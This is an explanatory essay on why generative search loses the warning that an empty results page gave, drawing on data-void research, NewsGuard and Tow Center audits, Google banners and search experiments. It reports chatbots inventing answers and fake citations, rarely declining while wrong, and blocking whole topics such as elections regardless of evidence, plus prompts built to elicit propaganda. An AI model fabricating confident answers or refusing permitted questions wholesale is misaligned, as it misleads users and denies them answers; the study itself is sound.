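# Generative systems and the loss of the empty search result as a safety signal

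## What an empty page of search results tells the person searching

A search engine responds to a query with a list of documents, and the list is empty when no document fits. A generative system, such as a chatbot, composes an answer in its own words. The difference matters most when little or no information about the subject exists. An empty list, or a list of odd and obscure pages, gives the searcher a reason to doubt what they searched for. A generated answer may not give that warning, because it can be as fluent about a product that doesn't exist as about aspirin.

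*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) opens with a parent who wants to know whether a supplement called "Ulvexa", a name invented for the paper, is safe for a child. Suppose that nobody has yet published anything about Ulvexa, and the parent types the name into a search engine. The results page is empty or suggests a similar spelling. This is informative, because a children's supplement that people really buy would have left traces in online shops and parents' forums. If the parent asks a chatbot instead, it replies with a paragraph. That paragraph may be an abstention, meaning that the chatbot declines to answer, says it does not know, or says that no such product exists. Or it may contain a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that has no basis in the chatbot's sources or in the world, such as a recommended dose. The question "Is Ulvexa safe?"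 makes a hallucination more likely because it assumes that Ulvexa exists.

When asked about something that does not exist, generative systems have sometimes made up an explanation and sometimes said that it does not exist. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, asked two AI search services about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that does not exist. Both services returned confident explanations with fake citations, where an older search engine would typically have shown a "no match found" page. Two years later, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 things they had invented, before publishing anything about them, and 17 of the replies denied that the item existed. That count probably slightly overstates how often ChatGPT recognizes an invention, because the researchers had kept only inventions on which it had already found little or nothing.

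### Four situations that can look alike

A parent who gets poor search results for Ulvexa could be in any of several situations, and would want to act differently in each.

If a search for Ulvexa returns nothing, Ulvexa may not exist. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), a report on how manipulators exploit gaps in search results, gives the extreme case of a random string of characters, which will probably return no results because no page contains it.

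Ulvexa may also exist but be missing from the search engine's index, the stored catalogue of pages that it searches. If a small firm launched the product last week, for example, the results page would look the same as if the product were fictitious. In their experiment, Guerra and colleagues put 15 pages on newly created websites and left search engines to discover them unaided. Twenty-five days after launch, none of 135 answers from three web-searching chatbots cited, used or listed any of those pages, though all of them had been on the public web the whole time. Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* mentions two innocent reasons for thin results, an overly specific query and a topic so new that reliable sources have not yet published on it.

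A third possibility is that pages about Ulvexa exist but all of them are unreliable, say the seller's own site and two anonymous blogs. The warning is then which sites appear on the results page. Guerra and colleagues argue that a results page shows the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source among them, and that a chatbot's response suppresses it. The number of results does not help here. When Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results. Most of those on the front page came from services that generate a page for every town in the country, such as weather and business directories. Google also puts a warning banner above some results that it judges low in quality, low in relevance or fast-changing (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Data Voids and Warning Banners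 on Google Search*).

Finally, Ulvexa may be a real product that a medicines regulator, a children's hospital and a consumer group have all advised against. The search then returns a warnings-only page, a full list with good sources in which every reputable entry is a warning against the product or a report that it is a fraud. A parent can get the warning from the headlines alone. A generated answer may omit it, depending on which sentences the system takes from the pages. In December 2023, Memon and West searched for "beneficial effects of nicotine" and got a generated list of benefits, including better mood and concentration. The list cited an article explaining why smoking is addictive. The article did contain those points, as the first step in its account of how dependence and withdrawal develop, but the generated answer left out the rest of the account.

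### Why a search can come back empty and an answer cannot

The oldest kind of computer search works by exact matching. The system keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each term in a collection. Given the query "ulvexa AND children", it returns the documents that appear on both terms' lists, so if no document contains "ulvexa", it returns nothing. *The extended Boolean model versus ranked retrieval*, a section of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, notes that a document either matches such a query or does not. Until the early 1990s this was the main or only kind of search that large commercial providers offered, and it was still the default in 2005 at Westlaw, the largest commercial legal search service. An empty result from such a system means that no document in the collection satisfies the query as typed, so a typing error can also produce one.

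Exact matching misses documents that express the same idea in other words, and this limitation helped to push the field towards matching by meaning. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes the now common design. A language model turns the query into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the same for every document, so that the system can compare their meanings as positions in one space. The system scores each document $d_i$ against the query $q$, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

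$$\text{score}(q, d_i) = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

It then returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores, where $k$ is a number the designer fixes in advance. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) defines this top-k retrieval problem as finding the $k$ vectors most similar to the query. The definition sets no minimum similarity. With $k = 5$ and a million passages on health, queries about aspirin and Ulvexa each return five passages, although those for Ulvexa will concern other supplements or children's health in general. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with a web cache, a store of saved pages, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page. A semantic search returns its top $k$ passages even when the answer is not in its index. A designer can add a cut-off score below which the system returns nothing. Without one,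 low scores may still indicate the gap, but a bare list of five passages doesn't show them.

Text generation has no built-in equivalent of an empty search result. Language models work as next-word predictors, in Memon and West's phrase. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one, so there is always something to write next, even if the training data contained no facts about the subject. The model writes a sentence such as "I can find no product of that name" only when its training and the text in front of it make that sentence more likely than a description of a supplement. Exact matching reports an absence automatically, but a language model has to compose the report, and training can make it better or worse at doing so.

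Many current systems are search-augmented models, which are language models that can run searches and read the results before answering. In the simplest arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches the passages closest to the question, adds them to the question, and has the model write from the combined text. Engineers introduced this to reduce hallucination, and it often does when the passages contain the answer. The effect is less clear for Ulvexa, since the model now has five passages about supplements to write from. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones, which have no correct answer. Products differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), one commercial system answered 53 of 54 questions on which its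 knowledge base held nothing, while two others answered 9 and 12.

The choice between a search engine and a chatbot is also less clear than it was. Rijo's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) says that Google's AI Mode splits a question into many related searches and writes one response with links. Kerns's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) reports that some ordinary Google results pages now open with a long generated summary above the list of websites. Someone who thinks they are using a results page may therefore read a generated answer first and never reach the list.

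### Data voids

Some queries return millions of good pages and some return none, but a long tail of queries returns a few pages, many of them bad. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for queries like these, where little reliable material exists and whatever anyone has published fills the results. Most data voids do no harm. *Data Void Exploits* notes that random strings and uncommon phrases can fail to return anything meaningful without consequence, and that the trouble starts when the gap concerns a significant or emerging topic. A result's position also matters, because few people look far down the list. Golebiewski and boyd report that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead anyone to a second page of results.

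The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report describes five kinds of data void. Breaking-news voids open when an event sends many people searching for a name that few had searched for before. After a 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, for example, false claims about the gunman's politics reached the front page of results within hours. Strategic new terms, such as "crisis actors", are phrases that manipulators coin, surround with their own pages and then push into wider use. Outdated terms are words that publishers have dropped but searchers still type, so anyone who publishes new pages using them has little competition. Fragmented concepts arise when different names for one subject lead to separate clusters of pages. In 2018, for example, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" brought up different accounts of the same scandal. Problematic queries are disturbing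 or loaded searches, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", that keep returning bad pages until somebody publishes good ones that outrank them.

Ulvexa is a strategic new term. In Guerra and colleagues' story, the hoaxer chooses the name because no information about it exists online, publishes a few pages about it, and mentions the product in a parents' forum so that people will look it up. The hoaxer publishes the pages so that a parent who searches won't see the empty results page that would have alerted them.

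### What the signal is worth

How much an empty page should change a searcher's mind depends on how often searches for real products return one and how often searches for unreal products do. A product is "real" here if somebody makes it under that name and with the claimed contents. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose the parent starts out undecided, with a 50% belief that Ulvexa is real, and suppose that 2% of real products and 70% of unreal ones give an empty page. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

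$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.70 \times 0.5} \approx 0.03$$

For example, if someone searches for 100 real products and 100 unreal ones, 72 of the searches return an empty page, and only 2 of those 72 are for real products. An empty page therefore lowers the searcher's belief that a product is real from 50% to about 3%.

If the search engine is replaced by a system that answers every question in the same confident manner, all 200 products get an answer. Half of them are real, so the parent's belief that a product is real stays at 50%. A better system answers for 99% of real products and a third of unreal ones. An answer from that system raises the belief to about 75%, because roughly 33 unreal products get an answer alongside 99 real ones. An abstention is much more informative. It lowers the belief to about 1.5%, because only 1 of the roughly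 68 products without an answer is real.

| Illustrative system | Responds with something: real products | Responds with something: unreal products | Belief after a response | Belief after an empty page or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 98% | 30% | 77% | 3% |
| Answers everything alike | 100% | 100% | 50% | does not occur |
| Abstains on two-thirds of unreal products | 99% | 33% | 75% | 1.5% |

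On these numbers, the generative system that abstains fairly well is about as informative as the search engine, so a generative system does not necessarily destroy the signal. Whether real ones do depends on their actual rates. The table counts only whether something comes back and leaves out what a full results page shows about its sources. It also concerns only whether a product exists, and a real product can still be dangerous to a child.

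The result depends heavily on the inputs. A parent who heard about Ulvexa from a trusted friend might start out 90% sure it is real, and the same empty page would lower that only to about 20%. If search engines cover this kind of product badly, so that 20% of real ones give an empty page, the undecided parent ends at 22% instead of 3%. Hoaxers can also change the rates. If they publish enough for 95% of nonexistent products to return some page, a non-empty page leaves the undecided parent at about 51%, barely more than without a search. Any warning would then have to come from the pages themselves, from who published them and what they advise.

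## The view that generated answers remove a warning people relied on

Critics of generative search argue that people used the results page itself as evidence, and that a generated answer takes this evidence away when the searcher most needs it. They say companies then made matters worse by getting their chatbots to decline fewer questions. Researchers have measured how rarely chatbots decline and how often their answers are wrong, but the critics use examples to argue that people relied on the old warning and are worse off without it.

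### Comparing sources as part of searching

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) replied to proposals from Google for a search system that would answer questions the way an expert does. They objected that fetching an answer is only part of searching, since people often don't know how to put what they need into words until they have looked through what is there.

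Proponents of this view give the example of a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A list of results doesn't label the predatory ones, but it lets the tenant see that the sources are of different kinds. A generated answer might draw on any combination of them, leaving the tenant no way to work out who is offering help.

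Another example is a person in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse but doesn't know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. A search engine returns numbers from several organizations, which suggests that the question is incomplete. A chatbot would probably give one number. In an interview for the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender described a friend who was on the wrong medical plan and waited a long time on hold to reach a nurse who couldn't help. Bender said that a page of links would have made the different plans easy to spot.

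Shah and Bender also worry about questions that contain a false assumption, because a system that simply answers such a question endorses the assumption. Their example is from 2021, when Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. That answer was a snippet of text from ordinary Google search, so the problem is answering such a question at all, whether or not a chatbot does it. They also criticize search engines, calling a system that shows fringe pages next to credible ones "clearly insufficient", and they want tools that help people tell sources apart.

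Shah and Bender reasoned through scenarios and did not observe anyone searching. They say only that the searcher in the nurse example has a chance of noticing the organizations' names, a modest claim that probably fits the evidence.

### Guessing where a search engine would have found nothing

Memon and West applied the argument to the empty result. They say that language models tend not to express uncertainty, so a generative search engine without guardrails tends to guess. Their evidence on this point is a query about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which they put to Perplexity on January 18, 2024 and to Arc Search on February 15. Jevin is West's first name, so West could confirm that no such theory existed. But this was one query on two products, almost three years ago, so it shows that the failure could happen but not how often. ChatGPT later denied that most of Guerra and colleagues'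 inventions existed, which suggests that the failure has since become less common, at least for that product.

Memon and West add that search may seem more reliable as it becomes less so, because readers trust a confident answer at the top of a page. They did not themselves test whether readers do this. To support the claim that search is becoming less reliable, they cite a study of four generative search engines, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences.

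A related failure reached a much larger audience a few months later, in May 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. People began asking how many rocks they should eat. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported the answer that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day, and that people could hide rocks in ice cream or peanut butter. The text came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but the overview cited ResFrac, a site that had copied the article.

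Google explains in *AI Overviews* that the query was a data void, meaning that hardly anyone had asked the question before and hardly any page seriously considers it. A geological software company had republished the satire, and the overview faithfully linked to one of the only sites that dealt with the subject. Google says that AI Overviews generally do not make things up as other chatbots might, because they show only information that top web results back up.

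If that is right, the rocks answer supports the critics better than an outright invention would. The model took a real sentence from almost the only page available, but its answer didn't show how little else there was. A searcher looking at a list would probably have seen some satire, a software firm and no health agency, and concluded that the advice had no reliable source.

Several of Google's repairs involve saying less. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, restricted overviews on queries where they had not been helpful, and limited the use of satire and forum advice. When Google withholds an overview, users still see the ordinary results page, with whatever warning it carried. A stand-alone chatbot has no such page to show. Google gave no figure for how often data voids had produced bad overviews. It said that many of the screenshots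 in circulation were fakes, and that in its tests overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page directly.

### Eight search tools and 1,600 excerpts

A larger February 2025 study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, was published in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight generative search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so the researchers did not expect every answer to be correct, but they expected a tool that couldn't find an article to decline to answer or express some doubt.

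The eight tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signaled a lack of confidence in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. It was the only tool to answer all 200 queries, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered, while every other tool was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more articles right than their cheaper versions but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

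Copilot's caution only loosely resembles the warning an empty search result gave, because it didn't depend on whether there was an answer to find. Copilot declined most often, even though none of the 20 publishers had blocked its crawler and it could in principle have reached all of the articles. Gemini's refusals didn't depend on whether there was an answer either. It declined when an excerpt seemed to be about politics, even where the publisher allowed its crawler, and suggested that the user try Google Search.

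The test also reveals less about search engines than it seems to. The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article among Google's first three results, which guaranteed Google a perfect success rate and left untested what it does with an excerpt it can't place. Because every article existed, the Tow Center measured how a tool behaves when its own search fails. It found fairly clearly that in early 2025 most tools wrote an answer when they could have reported the failure. It ran each excerpt once per tool, and a second run would have given somewhat different numbers.

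Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited links that led to error pages. Anyone who clicked one would have got a warning equivalent to an empty search result, but only after reading a confident answer.

### NewsGuard's audits

The figures that best fit the view that things got worse come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the ten leading chatbots gave a non-response to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off, in which chatbots that gained web search stopped declining to answer and started repeating what they found.

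Each audit in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online, with three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt is a request for details that presupposes the claim is true, and the "malign actor" prompt is an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The 30 prompts produce 300 responses from ten chatbots, and analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

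Other published monthly results complicate this account. The last column below shows the share of answers, excluding non-responses, that repeated the falsehood. That column and the 65% figure for debunks in the last row are calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunk | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
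| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

In August 2024, chatbots gave no response to 31 of every 100 prompts, according to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). A year later they responded to every prompt, and there were 17 more falsehoods and 14 more debunks per 100. If the 2024 non-responses had fallen at random across the claims and nothing else had changed, answering those prompts would have added about 8 falsehoods per 100, based on the 26% rate among the prompts that were answered. The actual increase was about twice that. Chatbots in 2024 may have tended to decline the prompts they would have got wrong, which would have made a non-response a useful warning.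 Alternatively, the claims of August 2025 may have been harder, or the web pages about them worse. NewsGuard uses new claims every month, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

The other months are evidence against a simple trade-off between non-responses and false claims. Between NewsGuard's first audit, the July *AI Misinformation Monitor* (2024), and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), non-responses fell from 29% to 5%, and false claims also fell, from 30% to 20%. NewsGuard suggests that July 2025 had fewer of the breaking stories that leave a gap for rumors. In NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), non-responses dropped by about 11 points in a single month while false claims did not change, so the net effect was a matching rise in debunks.

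The 300 responses are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they concern only ten claims. A single claim that every chatbot repeated on every prompt would add ten percentage points to the month's rate. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports a partial example from June 2025, when six of 11 chatbots repeated as fact the story that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. The British newspaper The Telegraph had also advanced the story, so a list of links would have given little warning either.

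NewsGuard has a commercial stake in these numbers because it sells testing to AI companies, licenses its database of false claims to them, and promotes its own news chatbot with the 35% figure. That is a reason to examine the choice of months carefully, but not to assume that the counts are wrong. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) also discloses the awkward fact that its broader fail rate, which counts a non-response as a failure, fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

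The rate has since fallen slightly, to just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity that was not involved in those audits, reported in August 2026 that several models still gave it misinformation about fakes and false claims, both before and after it published its own checks. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published the same month, found that chatbots failed less often than search results.

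### Why chatbots declined in 2024

A refusal, like an empty page, is informative only if it comes more often for false claims than for true ones. Even an uninformative refusal would have protected the reader from a falsehood and might have sent them to look elsewhere. NewsGuard's audits are evidence that some of this protection was lost, but they test only false claims, so they don't show that the refusals were informative.

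Many of the earlier chatbots' refusals probably did not depend on whether a claim was false. NewsGuard itself says that these chatbots cited data cut-offs or refused to comment on sensitive topics. A model without web access has no information about events after its training data ends, so it will decline a question about last week's shooting whether the rumor in the question is true or false. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that, between the audits, companies updated their chatbots to answer more prompts and gave them access to the web. Because both changes happened in the same year, we can't tell from the audits which of them raised the number of false claims.

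Blocks on whole topics were common at the time. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reports that providers had installed "blocking" mechanisms to turn away questions about elections. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* notes that Google limited Gemini's answers on elections in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Memon and West encountered something similar in November 2023, when Google's generative search gave no answer to "problems with aborting pregnancy" but a well-sourced one to "problems with abortion". For "problems with abort", it took figures from a news article on the dangers of *not* ending a pregnancy after the waters break early and presented them as risks of abortion. The amount of published information on abortion was the same each time, so the missing answer did not indicate a shortage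 of information.

NewsGuard's malign prompts, which ask chatbots to write propaganda, complicate the count further. A chatbot's refusal to write propaganda does not indicate what evidence exists. VOA reported that these prompts accounted for around 70% of the repeated falsehoods in one 2024 audit. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using them because real users include propagandists, which is fair for a test of misuse. But only non-responses in which the chatbot says it lacks the information are relevant to whether a warning has been lost, and the published totals combine them with every other kind.

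Perplexity is a useful comparison because it was already a web-search product in early 2024. The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Gaining web access or refusing less often can't explain this decline, since Perplexity already searched the web and had answered every time. The cause may have been harder claims, worse web pages or a change in the product, and it could have affected the other chatbots as well.

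A larger study of everyday news questions found that refusals became rarer while answers improved, which is some evidence against the trade-off. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters put 3,113 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused 17 of them, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Most of the questions had answers, however, so the study is weak evidence of how assistants respond when there is nothing to find.

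The EBU study also found that the assistants sometimes reported finding nothing and were sometimes wrong when they did, which neither side of the argument tends to mention. ChatGPT wrongly reported to the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on the World Cup. When a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found no coverage on the Georgian site 1tv.ge. It then answered that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not, an inference that an empty results page would have left to the reader.

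## The view that search engines rarely gave that warning

Critics compare generated answers with a search engine that returns nothing when there is nothing to find. Skeptics reply that the big search engines had almost stopped doing that before chatbots arrived. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral. If the skeptics are right, readers often lose little when a chatbot doesn't warn them that there is nothing to find, because Google probably wouldn't have warned them either.

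### How often a search came back empty

An April 2020 news item on the forum MalwareTips said that pages with no results were increasingly rare because the web kept growing and Google kept getting better at indexing it. In September 2024, Robertson, Williams and their co-authors ran 1.4 million queries through Google for a study of its warning banners. Google answered 6,081 of them (0.42%) with a notice that the search "did not match any documents". The rate was probably similar a year earlier. In October 2023, Google estimated zero results for about 1% of the same queries, but 44% of those pages still listed at least one result, which leaves roughly 0.6% with none.

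These figures are weaker evidence for the skeptics' view than they seem. Most searches are for things that exist, so even an engine that returned an empty page for every invented product, and for nothing else, would have a very low rate of empty results. The study didn't measure the relevant number, which is the share of searches for nonexistent things that come back empty.

There is still reason to expect that share has fallen. Tucker (2020) explained in *Getting to great matches in Google Search* that Google matches concepts as well as exact words. A query containing one invented word can therefore still return results.

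Google was also answering some questions directly, including ones with a false premise. In 2022 Google reported that the query "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had produced a featured snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death. After Google trained its systems to detect false premises, it showed 40% fewer snippets for such questions, so most presumably still got one.

### Google's three warning banners

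Google introduced its three kinds of warning banner between 2020 and 2022.

The low-relevance banner came first, in April 2020. It appears when Google has found nothing that fits the query particularly well, and it reads "It looks like there aren't any great matches for your search" (or "many great matches"). It is the closest of the three to an empty result, but the poor matches still appear below it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Launches Search Tips For Queries That Do Not Return Great Matches* (2020), Google hid those matches behind a button during testing but showed them at launch.

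The second banner, from June 2021, says that the results "are changing quickly". Google shows it when a topic is developing fast and a range of sources has not yet covered it. Search Engine Land's *Google Search notice warns searchers when results are new and possibly unreliable* reports an example from Danny Sullivan of Google. People had begun searching for a police video from Wales, but little good material about it existed, and Google expected more to appear.

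The low-quality banner followed in 2022, for searches where Google lacks confidence in the results as a whole. It reads "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search". Of Google's banners, this one best suits a data void. Google said it doesn't mean that any particular result is bad.

### How rarely the banners appeared

Robertson and colleagues collected the first page of Google results for the same 1.4 million queries three times, about five months apart.

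| Wave | Any banner | Low-relevance | Changing quickly | Low-quality | Average source quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 14,424 (1.00%) | 14,121 | 2 | 301 (0.021%) | 0.783 |
| March 2024 | 13,629 (0.95%) | 13,406 | 2 | 221 (0.015%) | 0.788 |
| September 2024 | 18,603 (1.29%) | 18,593 | 10 | 0 | 0.792 |

The queries came from social media posts that linked to a page of search results, usually to get other people to run the search, so they are not a sample of what people ordinarily type. They also date from 2006 to 2023, which matters most for the "changing quickly" banner, because a story that is no longer breaking doesn't trigger it. The 14 sightings are therefore very weak evidence of how often people following a live story saw that banner.

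The evidence is stronger for the low-quality banner. The banner was more likely to appear when the results came from poorly rated sites and when the query contained words linked to conspiracy theories, as Google intended. But it never appeared for queries restricted to particular sites. Someone could post a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" confined to Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero, and people who followed the link would see no warning.

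The banner could also appear for a query and be missing when the same query was repeated a few hours later. In June 2024 the researchers reran the 301 queries that had received the banner the previous October, 73 times at intervals of roughly four hours. On average, 3.2% of the queries that had a banner in one round had lost it by the next. Across all rounds, 40 queries always had the banner, 166 never did, 90 varied and five returned no results.

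The low-quality banners then disappeared. In *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, Williams (2025) says that the team found none in August 2024, on several computers in different US states, and that Google had announced no change. Better results don't explain the disappearance, because average source quality barely changed across the three waves and fell slightly, from 0.627 to 0.619, among queries that had received the banner in both earlier waves.

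To estimate how many data voids Google had left unmarked, Robertson and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict where Google placed its low-quality banners. They trained it on the 301 queries with a banner and 903 without one, using the text of each query and the sites and titles in its results. At a confidence threshold of 90%, the network classified 1.16% of pages in October 2023 and 0.44% in March 2024 as needing a banner, 58 and 29 times as many as Google had marked.

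Those multiples are less certain than the finding that banners were rare. The network was trained on one query with a banner for every three without, but only about one in 4,800 queries in the full collection had one. Even a small rate of false positives would therefore add many pages to the count, and two people checked only the network's 20 most confident predictions. A simpler rule, which counts any page with an average source quality of 0.5 or less, gives a similar total of 0.6% to 0.8%. But only 18% of the pages that Google marked in October 2023 meet that rule, so the banners and the quality scores often differed on which pages were poor.

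It is unclear whether the low-quality banner has returned. An undated Google help page still lists it as something users might see, which could mean that Google restored the banner or that nobody updated the page. Poynter (2025) reports that Google is phasing out another explicit signal, the labels that pointed searchers to fact-checks.

Google kept the low-relevance banner, however, and it became more common in the last wave. The skeptics have a strong case about warnings of unreliable sources, which Google almost never gave even when it had a banner for them, but a weaker one about warnings that nothing matched.

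### What happened when people searched to check false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) offers the best evidence against the idea that a results page without a banner still warns readers through the sites it lists. It reports five experiments in which American participants judged whether popular recent news articles were true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers served as the correct answer for each article.

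In two of the experiments, one group was encouraged or told to search online and another was not. In the other three, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Study | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
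| 1 | Two groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Before and after searching, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Two groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

In study 1, searching increased the number of false articles rated true by 19%. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way.

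The last column shows that searching also raised belief in true articles. In studies 1 and 5, it did so slightly more than it raised belief in false ones, so people mainly became more willing to believe whatever they had looked up, rather than worse at telling true from false. In the other three studies, belief in false articles rose more, so searching probably harmed people's judgment.

In Study 5, the researchers also recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Of the people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one result from an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. The increase in belief occurred among people for whom at least 10% of the links were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so something about the searchers could explain part of this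 difference.

The wording of a query greatly affected what people saw. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" brought up unreliable results 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without that word never did.

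This is strong evidence that poor results often fail to deter people, but weaker evidence about a full data void, because results counted as unreliable if one link in ten was bad. Many of these people may have seen a mostly respectable page with one or two sites repeating the story, which looks like corroboration. The experiments did not isolate the different case of a parent who finds only the seller's own site and two anonymous blogs.

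Outside researchers raised other doubts in Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that some participants did not choose for themselves whether to search. Joel Breakstone of Stanford noted that searching raised belief more for articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed, so confusing stories may explain some of the effect. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants gave misleading videos an average credibility score of 2.2 before an internet search and 1.9 after.

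### NPR's comparison of chatbots and search engines

NPR put the same questions to search engines and chatbots in July 2026, whereas Aslett and colleagues had not tested chatbots and the NewsGuard audits had not tested search engines. Working with NewsGuard, NPR took 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened. The other assumed that it had, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which was about a site that Russia had shelled.

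The 30 questions went to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed in 12 of 180 responses (7%) and the first pages of search results in 18 of 120 (15%). The test also covered 62 AI summaries from the top of results pages, which failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, but most of Bing's failed.

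NPR had to define failure differently for each kind of tool. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A page of links failed if its only relevant results repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one accurate link anywhere was enough for the page to pass.

The ranking depends partly on the leniency of both tests. Chatbots fully debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time, but roughly 33 responses neither debunked it nor failed outright. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers. If such muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots' failure rate rises to about 25%, above the search engines' 15%. But the search engines got full credit for pages that mixed true and false links, which are muddled too.

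The sample is also small, since all 300 results come from 15 narratives. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have done worse than Google on Russian propaganda and pulled the average down. Google objected that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair objection to using the figures as an overall error rate, but less so to using them to study data voids, which involve rare queries.

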